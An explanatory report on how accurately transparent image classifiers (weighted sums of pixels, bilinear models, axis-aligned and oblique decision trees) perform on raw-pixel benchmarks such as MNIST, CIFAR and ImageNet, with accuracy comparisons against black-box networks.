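# How accurately transparent classifiers recognise images from raw pixels

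## What do "transparent" and "raw pixels" mean here?

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel for brightness, usually from 0 to 255, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. A classifier is any procedure that turns those numbers into a category. Modern classifiers learn from a large collection of labelled examples, called the training set. A program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit those examples. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set that was not used in training.

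A transparent classifier is a model whose whole computation, from input to decision, consists of parts that a person can state and inspect directly. The most accurate classifiers today are deep neural networks, which are called black boxes because nobody can in practice tell what they have learned by reading their millions of parameters, though anyone can print them out. How much less accurate a transparent classifier is depends a lot on the images.

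### The benchmarks

Five collections of labelled images are the usual benchmarks. MNIST, the easiest, consists of handwritten digits. According to *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, the digits came from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and no writer contributed to both the training set and the test set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, created by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contain small colour photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred finer ones, including five kinds of tree.

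The version of ImageNet that most researchers use contains photographs from the web, sorted into 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the dataset's makers queried image search engines, paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture contained the named object, and included 120 breeds of dog to test fine distinctions. Objects appear at any angle and against any background, and those in the same class can look very different. Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class subset, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. *Combining Adam and its Inverse Counterpart to Enhance Generalization* (2026) points out that the shrinking blurs the pictures and so makes them harder to classify.

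| Benchmark | Image size | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Images for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | varies; usually resized to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

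The organisers of the ImageNet challenge kept the labels of the official test images secret, so researchers normally report accuracy on the 50,000 public validation images. Papers on Tiny-ImageNet, for example *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026), also report validation accuracy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) defines top-1 accuracy as the share of images for which the model's first guess matches the label, and top-5 accuracy as the share for which the label is among its first five guesses. A standard network in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) scored 69.25% top-1 and 88.57% top-5 on ImageNet. In this report, accuracy means top-1 unless stated otherwise.

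### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters, which are grids of weights (say 5×5), across the image. At each position it multiplies each of the 25 pixels underneath by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, so the result is large wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Because the same filter is applied at every position, a stroke or an edge produces the same response wherever it lies. A pooling layer then merges neighbouring responses, which makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, and the next layer applies new filters to the pooled responses. After a few rounds, a single number can depend on a large part of the picture. LeCun's *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition* presents a digit recogniser with two such rounds and about 60,000 parameters, which misclassified 0.8% of the MNIST test digits. A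 training algorithm, not a person, sets the filters, adjusting all the layers at once to reduce the errors. ResNets are a family of convolutional networks that add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes much deeper networks trainable.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16×16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224×224 image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers by learned weighted sums and adds a code for the patch's position. In an attention layer, the network computes a weight for every pair of patches from their contents, then updates each patch with a weighted blend of all the others. A patch in one corner can therefore draw on a patch in the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter there combines only nearby pixels. Attention layers alternate with small ordinary networks that process each patch separately,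 and a last layer converts the result into class scores. The blending weights change with every image, so no fixed table can show which parts of the picture feed into which.

In both designs, the layers before the final decision step form the backbone, the learned network that turns an image into features. The final step is often a weighted sum. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet with one weighted sum on top of a pretrained backbone. Anyone can inspect that sum, but its inputs come from a black box, so the classifier as a whole is not transparent.

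### Four meanings of transparency

The word covers at least four properties, and a model can have one of them without the rest.

In one sense, a classifier is transparent if every operation is readable, meaning that it makes sense when written out. A decision tree compares one value with a threshold at each fork, a rule combines a few such conditions with "and", and a logic gate takes two bits and returns one. Even when the steps are readable, there can be too many of them to follow. In *ResoLUT*, Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) built an image classifier from lookup tables, with some whole-number arithmetic between the layers. Each table takes four bits and stores one answer for each of the sixteen possible inputs. Every table can be printed, but the version that scores 95.59% on CIFAR-10 has 6.39 million of them.

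Additive evidence is a different property. It means that the score for a class is exactly the sum of contributions from separate parts of the image, so a person can see how much each part raised or lowered the score. The simplest case is a weighted sum of pixels, in which each pixel contributes its brightness times its weight. These contributions are exact, unlike the heat maps that researchers compute afterwards to approximate what a black box relied on. But additivity does not guarantee that a person can see how each contribution was computed, because an opaque network may score each patch of the image.

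Some designers instead start with a mathematical goal for the features, such as compressing them, and derive each layer as a step towards that goal. Every layer then has a known purpose, but this does not reduce the number of learned parameters or make them easier to read.

The most demanding property is simulatability, which means that a person can carry out the model's computation, or predict its output, in reasonable time. It depends on the model's size as much as on its form. Computing a weighted sum of MNIST's 784 pixels for each of ten classes takes 7,840 multiplications, or about eleven hours at five seconds each. A model of the same form for ImageNet at 224×224 has more pixels and classes, so it takes some 150 million multiplications, or about 24 years without a break.

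All four tests apply to each model described below. Few models pass more than two of them on anything harder than digits.

### Where raw pixels end

Raw pixels are brightness or colour values that have been at most scaled or thresholded before they reach the model. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the usual routine for a pretrained ImageNet network, which is to resize the image to 224×224, subtract the average value of each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. This scaling is strictly harmless for many models, because a weighted sum can absorb the subtraction and division into its weights, and a decision tree can absorb them by moving its thresholds. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, but when *Tucker Attention* (2026) enlarges 32×32 CIFAR images to 224×224 for a vision transformer, the blending adds no information.

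Thresholding, or binarisation, turns pixel values into bits for models that accept only bits. A single cutoff distinguishes only dark from light, while several cutoffs keep more detail. Fojcik and colleagues compare each value with a series of cutoffs and record a 1 for every cutoff it exceeds, so 15 cutoffs distinguish 16 levels. Thresholding still loses some detail, but each bit refers to one pixel in one colour channel, so a reader can locate it in the image.

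Hand-built features are measurements that people design and compute from the image before learning starts, and they can make a classifier much more accurate. LeCun and colleagues list MNIST results for two boosted stump models, which add up the votes of many tests that each compare one value with one threshold. The model given raw pixels made 7.7% errors, and the one given Haar features, which are differences in brightness between adjacent rectangles, made 1.02%. But the gain depends on the learner. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) feeds edge measurements to a small neural network and gets 98.54% accuracy on MNIST, about what plain networks on the older list reach from pixels alone.

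Straightening tilted digits, called deskewing, is a borderline case of using raw pixels. It finds the main axis of the digit and shifts the rows of pixels until that axis is vertical. The output is still an image, but the step uses human knowledge about handwriting, and it cut the error of a linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4%. It is therefore sensible to treat 12.0% as the raw-pixel figure and label 8.4% as deskewed. Even the 12.0% figure involves some preprocessing, because MNIST's makers had already scaled every digit to fit a 20×20 box and centred it by its centre of mass. "Raw" on MNIST therefore means the files as distributed. Adding distorted copies of the training images leaves the test input unchanged but helps any model trained on them, so a fair comparison uses them for every model compared or for none.

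### Current scores and matched baselines

The MNIST results listed by LeCun and colleagues end in 2012 with an error of 0.23%, or 99.77% accuracy, from a committee of 35 convolutional networks. Those networks received digits adjusted to a standard width; the lowest listed error with no preparation is 0.35%. Later work may have removed a few of the remaining 23 mistakes in 10,000, but little improvement is possible. LeNet-5, a single small convolutional network trained without distorted copies of the images, had an error of 0.95%.

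For the CIFAR sets, *AdapterTune* (2026) reports 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 91.2% on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained vision transformer. These scores are strong but may not be records. On ImageNet, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports 91.1% for a model first trained on paired images and text. The best score seems to have barely changed since then, as the first-place model on the leaderboard in Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) had 91.0% in May 2026. Models trained on ImageNet alone score lower. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% for its own vision transformer and 85.5% for the best convolutional network.

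Figures from pretrained networks are the wrong comparison for most transparent models, which train only on the benchmark's own images. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) measured the effect of pretraining by training EfficientNet-B0 with and without it. With ImageNet pretraining, the network scored 97.35% on CIFAR-10 and 78.08% on Tiny-ImageNet. From scratch, with five times as many passes through the data, it scored 94.06% and 60.54%. (The pretrained network had an added advantage on Tiny-ImageNet because it had already trained on full-size images of the same 200 classes.) Comparing a transparent model with the pretrained version on Tiny-ImageNet would wrongly attribute 17.5 points of the difference to transparency instead of the extra data.

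A matched baseline is a black box of similar size, trained on the same data at the same resolution with similar effort. On CIFAR-10, such a baseline usually reaches about 93% to 97% accuracy. *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 93.1% for ordinary training from scratch, and 58.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The choice of baseline matters more on ImageNet. *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.5% for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 challenge, 69.8% for ResNet-18, 76.1% for ResNet-50 and 84.1% for the more recent ConvNeXt-Base. A transparent model with 60% accuracy would therefore beat AlexNet but trail ConvNeXt-Base by about 24 points.

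Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a more accurate one (the teacher), complicates matching. For a picture of a cat, the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities, perhaps 90% cat, 8% dog and 1% frog, which give the student more information than the label alone. Researchers commonly divide the teacher's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which enlarges the small ones. Fojcik and colleagues used a temperature of 2, gave the teacher's probabilities and the true labels equal coefficients, and also trained each layer of lookup tables to match the ResNet layer it replaced. They attribute most of their accuracy gains to better teachers. A distilled model is evidence that a transparent form can represent an accurate classifier, but it doesn't show whether training on pixels and labels, without a black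 box to copy, would have found that classifier.

### Accuracy gap and error ratio

There are two ways to express how far a transparent model trails:

accuracy gap = black box's accuracy − transparent model's accuracy

error ratio = transparent model's error rate ÷ black box's error rate

If a transparent model scores 99.0% on MNIST and a black box scores 99.8%, the gap is 0.8 points, but the transparent model makes five times as many errors, misclassifying 100 digits out of 10,000 where the black box misclassifies 20. If the scores on a harder benchmark are 60% and 80%, the gap is 20 points but the error ratio is only 2. The gap has to be small when both models score close to 100%, and the error ratio has little room to grow when both score far below that. Ratios based on few errors are also unreliable, since a count of 20 would typically vary by four or five through chance alone.

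The choice can reverse a conclusion. In the results of Fojcik and colleagues the ResNet teacher acts as the matched baseline for the lookup-table student (20 layers on CIFAR-10, 56 on the other two):

| Benchmark | Teacher | Student | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.81% | 95.59% | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.44% | 78.87% | 4.57 | 1.28 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | 58.30% | 53.69% | 4.61 | 1.11 |

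As the images get harder, the student falls further behind when measured by the gap but catches up when measured by the ratio. Both columns are correct, so anyone who claims that transparent models do worse on difficult images has to specify which measure they mean.

Faulty labels make both measures less reliable on ImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original validation labels with new human judgements and found them 90.02% accurate. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, cite an error rate of about 20% and add that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. Russakovsky and colleagues had found 5 errors in 1,500 test images. The estimates probably differ partly because people checked different things. The original workers confirmed that the named object was present, not that it was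 the only good answer. Wrong labels tend to push error ratios towards 1. If two models have error rates of 40% and 10%, the ratio is 4, but if wrong labels account for 5 points of each, the ratio of real mistakes is 35 to 5, or 7.

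## How well does a weighted sum of pixels classify images?

A weighted sum is the simplest classifier that takes pixels directly. It treats the image as a list of numbers x, one per pixel and colour channel. For each class k it has a list of weights w_k of the same length, plus one extra number b_k, the bias. The score for class k is

s_k = w_k · x + b_k

where the dot means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the products. The class with the highest score is the answer. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, used this linear classifier as the baseline in a comparison of digit recognisers. On 20×20 digits it had 4,010 parameters: 400 weights and a bias for each of the ten classes.

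Softmax regression is the same classifier, but it also converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class k, whose score is s_k, is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all classes j, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The class with the highest score is always the most likely, so the conversion never changes the prediction. Training uses the probabilities, because the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable.

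### Templates

For each training image, the training algorithm adds a small multiple of that image to the weights of the correct class. It also subtracts small multiples from the weights of the other classes, in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to each. If the weights start at zero, each class's weights w_k are therefore a combination of training images, some added and some subtracted. Since w_k has one number per pixel, a programmer can display it as a picture, for example with positive weights in blue and negative ones in red.

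Such a picture is called a template, and the score measures how well the image overlaps with it. *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017) points out that the horse template learned from CIFAR-10 seems to have two heads, because the classifier has to merge the left-facing and right-facing horses in the training photographs into one template.

The model's choice between two digits depends on the difference between their templates. Adding the same picture to all ten templates raises all ten scores equally and leaves every decision unchanged, so a positive weight in the template for 3 is not in itself evidence for a 3. Subtracting the template for 8 from the template for 3 and multiplying the result by the image, pixel by pixel, shows exactly why the model chose 3 over 8.

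### Where one template fails

A template for "vertical bar" in a 3×3 picture could have weights of +1 down the middle column and −1 everywhere else. If lit pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0, a bar in the middle column scores 3. Moving the bar one pixel to the right puts all three lit pixels on negative weights, so the score drops to −3. Reversing the contrast of the original picture, so that the middle column is dark and the other two are lit, gives a score of −6.

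A better choice of weights can't fix this. Suppose the task is to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones anywhere in a three-by-three image, which a child could do. The three possible vertical bars together cover each of the nine pixels exactly once, and so do the three horizontal bars. Whatever the weights are, the vertical bars' scores therefore add up to the same total as the horizontal bars' scores, namely the sum of all nine weights. This means no threshold can have all the vertical bars above it and all the horizontal bars below it, so no weighted sum of pixels can do the task.

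A vertical bar is recognisable because its lit pixels lie above one another, which is a relationship between pairs of pixels. In a weighted sum, however, each pixel's contribution is independent of its neighbours. The sum also ignores how the pixels are arranged. The University of British Columbia's *Visual Classification 2* slides note that turning a CIFAR-10 image into a list of 3,072 numbers discards its spatial structure. If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, a linear classifier would learn scrambled templates and be exactly as accurate.

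Reversing an image's contrast causes a similar problem. If pixel values run from −1 for black to +1 for white, the reversal changes the sign of every pixel, and so of the pixel part of every score. Without the biases, the class that scored highest would now score lowest. When a training set contains light objects on dark backgrounds about as often as the opposite, the two kinds of image largely cancel out in the template.

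### Accuracy on the benchmarks

MNIST avoids most of these difficulties because its digits all have the same polarity and are scaled and centred. The linear classifier still has an error of 12.0%, or 8.4% after the digits are straightened, which is roughly ten times LeNet-5's 0.95%. LeCun and colleagues also list a set of 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits, but it reduced the error on straightened digits only to 7.6%. Methods that compare whole images are so sensitive to alignment that some improve when the digits are centred by their bounding box instead of their centre of mass, according to the same page.

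A weighted sum of pixels can do somewhat better than the 12.0% error rate. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted softmax regression to MNIST pixels and got about 8% errors without straightening the images. The training objective probably explains the difference. In the MNIST table, a two-layer network trained to minimise squared error made 4.7% errors, while one trained on the softmax objective made 1.6%. The second network was larger, but size can't be the main reason, since an even larger, older network made 4.5% errors.

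Alain and Bengio also tested how much of the remaining error comes from the linear form. They passed the digits through the layers of a convolutional network with random, untrained weights and fitted softmax regression to the results. The error fell from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first step that replaces negative values with zero, which no weighted sum can reproduce.

The teaching site Clawdemy says a linear classifier is about 40% accurate on CIFAR-10, where objects vary in position, pose, colour and background. This round figure comes from course material rather than a documented experiment, but it is plausible. Accuracy is low partly because the classifier ignores how pixels are arranged and partly because it has only one template per class. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015) found in *How far can we go without convolution* that fully connected networks, which also ignore the arrangement but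 combine many templates, reach about 70%.

SVHN is a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, with more varied colours, fonts and lighting than MNIST. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) converted the images to greyscale and found that a linear model scored only 23%, against 85.7% for an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Linear models score about 90% on MNIST, and the classes can't explain the drop because both datasets have the same ten digits. Contrast reversal is a likely cause, since some house numbers are light on dark and others dark on light.

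| Benchmark | Weighted sum | Network for comparison | Accuracy gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, older training | 88.0% | LeNet-5, 99.05% | 11 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, softmax regression | about 92% | LeNet-5, 99.05% | 7 | 8 |
| SVHN, grey | 23% | one hidden layer, 85.7% | 63 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 40% | EfficientNet-B0 from scratch, 94.06% | 54 | 10 |

The network in the SVHN row is a weak baseline because it is not convolutional. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, the gap grows at least fivefold, while the error ratio stays around ten.

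There seems to be no primary source that reports the accuracy of a linear classifier on raw ImageNet pixels, either at full size or shrunk. Full-size images are impractical because a linear classifier at 224×224 would have about 150 million weights and only 1.28 million labelled images to set them with. Shrinking the images removes this obstacle. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017) offers all 1,000 classes at 32×32 pixels, for which a linear classifier needs about 3 million weights. Alain and Bengio report 99% error for a linear classifier at the input of ResNet-50, but to keep their classifiers small they first averaged each channel over the whole picture, so this one received only the mean red, green and blue of each photograph. Its accuracy of about 1% is ten times that of random guessing, but is little evidence of how accurate a linear classifier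 would be with all 150,528 pixel values.

### Using fewer pixels

A linear classifier should be easier to read if it has fewer weights, and an L0 penalty is one of two standard ways to achieve this. It adds a fixed amount to the training loss for every nonzero weight, or equivalently limits how many there may be. This directly controls the number of weights, but finding the best choice is hard. There are more than 10^79 ways to pick 50 pixels out of 784, so practical methods search only some of the possibilities or use bounds to rule most of them out.

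An L1 penalty is the usual substitute. Training minimises the ordinary error measure plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is. If the error term pushes a weight away from zero less strongly than this, the weight becomes exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights and few exact zeros. With ten classes, penalising each weight separately lets every class keep different pixels, while removing a pixel from the model altogether requires penalising its ten weights as a group.

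Tightening the limit on the number of pixels can only worsen the best possible fit to the training images. How quickly test accuracy falls depends on how much the discarded pixels duplicate the others. On MNIST, the first reductions lower accuracy little. The 8.4% result uses only 400 pixels, because LeCun and his co-authors left out the blank margin. Fine detail also matters little. In the MNIST table, a small convolutional network has an error rate of only 1.7% on digits shrunk to 16×16, or 256 pixels. Another classifier in that table has a 3.3% error rate. It reduces each digit to 40 principal components, the weighted sums of pixels along which the digits vary most, and then uses the products of all pairs of components.

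These results show that a few numbers are enough, but each number combines several pixels. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, and a principal component can draw on hundreds of pixels at once. A classifier restricted to a few dozen single pixels should lose accuracy sooner, because a thin pen stroke can pass between them.

Using only a sparse set of pixels also probably does not help the reader much. A doctor can learn something from a medical model that uses only age and blood pressure, because those two columns have meanings of their own and the unused columns measure different things. Pixel 312 has no meaning of its own, and pixel 313 nearly always has a similar value. If the useful evidence is that this part of the picture is lit, weights of 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3 on the two pixels give almost the same scores and the same L1 penalty. Which pixel keeps a nonzero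 weight then depends on small chance differences in the training data, so a second training run on a slightly different sample may keep the other one. A reader who takes the zero weight to mean "irrelevant" will be wrong. The sparse template also tends to look like scattered dots, whereas the full one at least showed a blurred digit.

Sparsity that follows the shapes in the image is more useful. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the training images, and their templates came to use fewer pixels. The remaining weights looked like strokes and whole digits, while weight on stray pixels near the border disappeared. They measured the effective number of pixels by dividing the square of the summed absolute weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives n when n weights are equal and the rest are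 zero. Their templates come from a slightly richer kind of model that can use pairs of pixels.

### Adding products of pixels

The bar problem becomes easy once the score can include products of pixel values. One such score adds 1 for every pair of lit pixels that touch vertically and subtracts 1 for every pair that touch horizontally. A vertical bar scores +2 in any of the three columns, and a horizontal bar scores −2 in any row. The rule also works when the contrast is reversed, since a dark vertical bar on a lit background scores +4 in the middle column and +1 in either side column.

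A quadratic model has a weight Q_ij for each pair of pixels i and j, and the score for a class is the sum of Q_ij·x_i·x_j over all pairs. For MNIST that makes 307,720 weights per class, counting each pixel's pairing with itself, which is too many to read one by one. A bilinear layer produces the same kind of score more compactly. It computes two sets of weighted sums of the same input and multiplies them in pairs, so each output has the form (w · x)(v · x). Multiplying out the brackets gives a weight of w_i·v_j for each pair of pixels. An ordinary network layer instead applies a nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the result can't be written as a finite table of pair weights.

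The table Q can be rewritten without any loss. Q is symmetric, or can be made so without changing any score, and a theorem of linear algebra guarantees that every symmetric table splits into perpendicular templates v_1, v_2 and so on, called eigenvectors, each with a strength λ_i, its eigenvalue. The score becomes

s = λ_1(v_1 · x)² + λ_2(v_2 · x)² + …

To compute the score, one matches the image against each template, squares each match, multiplies it by the template's strength and adds up the results. Because of the squaring, an image scores the same whether it resembles a template or its negative. The smallest example has two pixels and the score (x_1 − x_2)², which is 1 when exactly one pixel is lit and 0 otherwise. This score needs only one template, with one positive and one negative pixel, but no plain weighted sum of the pixels can produce these scores.

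Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, trained bilinear models on MNIST. Weighted sums turn the 784 pixels into 300 numbers, a bilinear layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums of those numbers, and a final set of weighted sums gives the ten scores. Accuracy was 98.05%, or 98.34% with random noise added at each layer during training. The higher accuracy corresponds to a 1.66% error rate, almost the same as the 1.6% of the ordinary two-layer network in the MNIST table and less than twice LeNet-5's 0.95%. Using products of pixels therefore recovers most of the accuracy that the linear classifier loses on digits.

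Most of the template strengths are close to zero, and keeping only the ten strongest templates per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The whole classifier then has a hundred templates, compared with ten for softmax regression. Adding noise removed large weights at the edge of the picture and improved accuracy. Also penalising squared weights made the templates even cleaner and easier to read, but lowered accuracy to that of the model with neither noise nor the penalty.

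In the later, longer paper, the two strongest positive templates for the digit 5 respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. Negative templates respond to signs that the digit is something else, such as an upward curve at the top right. The findings on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, are more about how the templates look than about the scores. Those templates detect particular edges, such as the ones around the gap between trouser legs.

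Two further experiments in that paper provide stronger evidence, since pictures that look sensible can still mislead. In one, Pearce and colleagues worked on a puzzle in which a network labels a digit "true" if it resembles one particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the data and a hint. A bilinear model trained on the same labels had one dominant template, which matched the hidden image. The method does not work on the puzzle's original network, which is not bilinear. In the other experiment, they noticed that models trained without noise had large weights on border pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of digits. They used those weights alone to build a faint border pattern that makes the model misread digits.

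The templates need to be read together. In the earlier paper's model, the strongest positive template for the digit 1 responds most to images of 4s. A negative template for horizontal lines in the middle of the image presumably cancels that response, but nobody could guess this from the first template alone. The model also still handles shifts awkwardly. When Pearce and colleagues trained it on digits moved by up to seven pixels, it learned copies of the same pattern at different positions, so the number of important templates grew. A convolutional network tolerates such shifts by applying a single filter at every position.

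Multiplication makes a much larger difference on house numbers. In experiments by Dooms and colleagues, one bilinear layer raised accuracy from the linear model's 23% to 83.8%, within two points of the ordinary one-layer network. Four bilinear layers reached 86.5%, against 88.0% for an ordinary network of that depth. This is strong evidence that the linear model failed because it could not represent interactions between pixels. None of these networks was convolutional, so the small gaps don't show how bilinear layers compare with the best vision models.

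Adding layers makes a model harder to read exactly. Each added layer doubles the number of pixels that one term can multiply together, so a term in a three-layer model can multiply up to eight. Splitting a two-layer model as described above gives every second-layer template its own set of first-layer templates, which can mean 300 × 300, or 90,000, per digit. Dooms and colleagues found a more efficient method that ranks directions by their effect on the whole network. In their three-layer house-number model, it removed about 70% of the dimensions without loss of accuracy. The first two layers were nearly linear, so they could trace the last layer's features back to recognisable digits. They expect deeper models to be harder to interpret in full. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) notes that the complete table of weights for a deep model of this type can be too large to write out, although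 some calculations on it can still be done layer by layer.

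## How far do decision trees and forests get on pixels?

A decision tree classifies an image through a series of yes-or-no tests, starting at the root. Each test compares one pixel with a threshold and sends the image down one of two branches, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a class label. A reader can write the route as an if-then rule, such as "if pixel 400 is brighter than 128 and pixel 210 is not, the digit is a 1". Researchers call these trees axis-aligned because each test involves a single input. Since the result of one test determines which test comes next, a tree can combine pixels in ways that a weighted sum can't.

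### Growing a tree one pixel at a time

Finding the best tree is computationally intractable, so the usual methods grow one greedily. CART (1984) starts with all the training images at the root and tries every pixel with every threshold. It keeps the test that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are on each side of the split. The common choice is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 if all the images belong to one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

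Suppose 50 zeros and 50 ones reach the root, so the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. A test on the centre pixel sends 45 ones and 5 zeros to the right and the other images to the left. Each side is now 90% one digit, with an impurity of 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. A test on another pixel sends 48 ones and 12 zeros to the right, leaving 2 ones and 38 zeros on the left. The impurities are 0.32 and 0.095, which average 0.23 when weighted by the 60 and 40 images. CART therefore picks the centre pixel, never revisits that choice, and repeats the search separately on each side. On MNIST the root alone has about 200,000 candidate tests, from 784 pixels with up to 255 thresholds each. Once the tree is large, CART prunes nodes that contribute little. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) still describes this greedy growth as a common way to train such trees.

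The three-by-three bars from the discussion of weighted sums show how greedy tree-building can fail. Four one-pixel tests can tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. If the centre pixel is lit, the bar is vertical exactly when the pixel above it is also lit. If the centre is dark, the bar is vertical when the middle pixel of the left or right column is lit, and otherwise horizontal. But every pixel lies in one vertical and one horizontal bar, so any first test leaves an even mix on both sides and the impurity stays at 0.5. The greedy search therefore has no basis for choosing one pixel over another, and a version that stops when no split lowers the impurity will never make the first split.

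*An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (Zharmagambetov, Hada and colleagues, 2019) reports 88.05% accuracy for CART on MNIST pixels. The tree had about 900 leaves and a depth of 19, so each image goes through at most 19 tests. C5.0, another greedy method, reached 88.31% with about 940 leaves. Softmax regression is more accurate than either, at about 92%, and uses only ten templates.

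A path of 19 tests uses at most 19 of the 784 pixels, and a small shift of a pen stroke can change the result of any of those tests. Growing the tree deeper lets a path test more pixels, but fewer training images reach each node. In a tree with 900 leaves, the average leaf has only 67 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

### Testing weighted sums

At each node, an oblique tree tests a weighted sum of pixels instead of a single pixel. In *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026), an image x goes right at a node if w · x + b > 0 and left otherwise, where each node has its own weights w and bias b. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, an early paper on the subject, notes that such tests divide the input space into polygons, whereas one-pixel tests produce only boxes. An oblique tree may therefore need fewer nodes, but *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient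 Descent* (2026) warns that its tests are harder to interpret, especially if few of the weights are zero.

Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán (2022), in *Pushing the Envelope of Gradient Boosting Forests via Globally-Optimized Oblique Trees*, built a task that shows the difference between oblique and axis-aligned trees. They divided each MNIST digit into four quadrants and added up the brightness in each. An image belonged to class 1 if one diagonal pair of quadrants was brighter than the other pair by at least 30, and to class 2 otherwise. Two weighted-sum tests express this rule exactly, and an oblique tree of depth 2 learned it with 0.96% error. A thousand axis-aligned trees, up to 40 levels deep and combined by boosting, did much worse. The task was designed to suit oblique trees, but differences in brightness between regions are common in real images.

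Training is difficult because CART can't try every possible set of 784 weights. OC1, an older method, changes one weight at a time and restarts from random positions. In the comparison by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, its trees averaged only 74.3% accuracy on MNIST, well below trees that test one pixel per split.

*Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali) introduces a much better method, tree alternating optimisation. It starts with a whole tree, which may come from CART or have random weights, and repeatedly improves the nodes. Each image follows a single route through the tree, so two nodes at the same depth never receive the same image. The program can therefore improve them independently while holding the rest of the tree fixed.

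To improve a node, the program sends every image that reaches it down both branches. If only one branch leads to the correct class, the program temporarily labels the image "left" or "right" to match that branch. It ignores the other images, because the node's decision doesn't affect whether they are classified correctly. A linear classifier can then learn to predict these labels. At a leaf, the program chooses the most common class among the images that reach it. The program works from the leaves up to the root, and repeats this until the training error hardly changes. An L1 penalty sets many of the weights to zero, and the program deletes branches that no longer receive any images. A better tree may still exist, since the method only guarantees that changing one level at a time no longer helps.

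Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali started with an oblique CART tree that had 410 nodes and 88.97% accuracy on MNIST. Optimisation raised the accuracy to 94.34% and reduced the tree to 230 nodes. A stronger penalty left only 37 nodes, with at most about six tests per image, and accuracy barely fell, to 94.31%. Zharmagambetov and colleagues later started from random weights and reached 94.74% with a tree of depth 8 and about 178 leaves, so nearly five times as many leaves gained less than half a percentage point. The same method improved one-pixel trees only from 88.05% to 88.52%. The large gain seems to need both weighted sums of pixels and a good way of setting the weights.

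The number of weights per node has to be estimated. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali report that 0.95% of weights are nonzero in the 37-node tree. That means each node uses about 7 pixels on average if the percentage is of the tree's own weights, or about 80 if it is of the weights in the original 410 nodes. The second reading is more plausible because the first would leave an average of fewer than two pixels per node in their smallest tree, which has 16 nodes and 0.22% nonzero weights. One node in that tree detects ink in the centre of the image and its absence at the sides, which would be hard to do with so few pixels.

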